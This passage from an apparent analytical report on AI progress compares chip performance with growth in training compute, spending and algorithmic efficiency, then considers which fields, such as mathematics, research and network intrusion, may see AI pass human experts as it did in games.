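Kling's Othello program improved because he bought a faster chip. The computing power behind general AI has grown much faster than chip performance, because companies also buy more chips and run them for longer. The next table compares Moore's law with estimates that Epoch AI published in 2024 and with its estimate of chip performance, which Rahman describes. The growth rates may have changed since then.

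| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 24 months |
| Performance of a leading AI chip | 1.35 times | 28 months |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4 times | 9.5 months |
| Computing power of the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | About 5.5 months |
| Efficiency of language-model training | About 2.8 times | 8 months |

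The last row means that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halved every eight months. Epoch's range for this halving time was 5 to 14 months, so it is the least certain figure in the table. Multiplying the yearly efficiency gain by the yearly growth in computing power gives an increase in effective computing power of about 12 or 13 times a year, or a doubling every 3.3 months. METR's task lengths double about every 3.6 months, but the two figures cover different periods, and their closeness may well be luck.

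Measured in doublings, better chips account for only about a fifth of the growth in training computing power. In the Connect Four experiments, programs gained 220 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training. With gains of that size, a program would take about 14 years to climb from 200 points below a champion to 200 above if its computing power grew only as fast as chips improve, but less than three years at the overall growth rate of 4.5 times a year. The time chess programs took to pass champions in the 1990s is therefore probably too long an estimate for general AI systems, at least while spending on them keeps growing rapidly.

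Spending is also the input whose growth is most certain to slow. If the cost of a training run kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in under eight years. Long before then, growth in computing power would have to fall towards the rate at which chips get better and cheaper. Electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity could limit growth sooner. In a 2024 review, Epoch AI judged these to be the tightest constraints, but still expected training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's to be feasible by 2030.

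A shortage of computers for experiments could also slow the improvement in algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubled pace at Anthropic as evidence against a severe shortage so far, because extra work by AI did speed up progress. Davidson still thinks that a shortage could appear later, and that the benefits of some new algorithms may appear only in ever larger training runs. If that is right, slower growth in spending would slow progress in algorithms and hardware at the same time.

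### Which fields repeat the game pattern

Mathematics most closely follows the pattern seen in games. AI took years to reach the level of a talented student, then little more than a year to solve problems that no one had solved. Performance on well-specified software tasks has also improved steadily and rapidly, but the scale used to measure it doesn't show the level of the best human. In image classification, the programs that seemed to pass humans in 2015 had beaten only one annotator on one test, as better marking later showed.

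A computer can check some AI research work, but the rest needs judgement. AI speeds up the checkable work considerably, but in 2026 it was still worse than good human researchers at open-ended questions. Nobody has yet seen AI pass experts in open-ended research the way it did in games. This doesn't rule out a similar jump, because Go programs also looked stuck at four handicap stones a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

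AI's progress relative to human experts is hardest to measure in diagnosis and network intrusion. No ranking of doctors shows how much better the best are than the average, and the published comparisons with AI began after it was already ahead. For network intrusion, there are no human scores. Institutes could fill this gap fairly cheaply by paying specialists of different standing to attempt the same test networks under the same conditions, preferably before the next model solves them.
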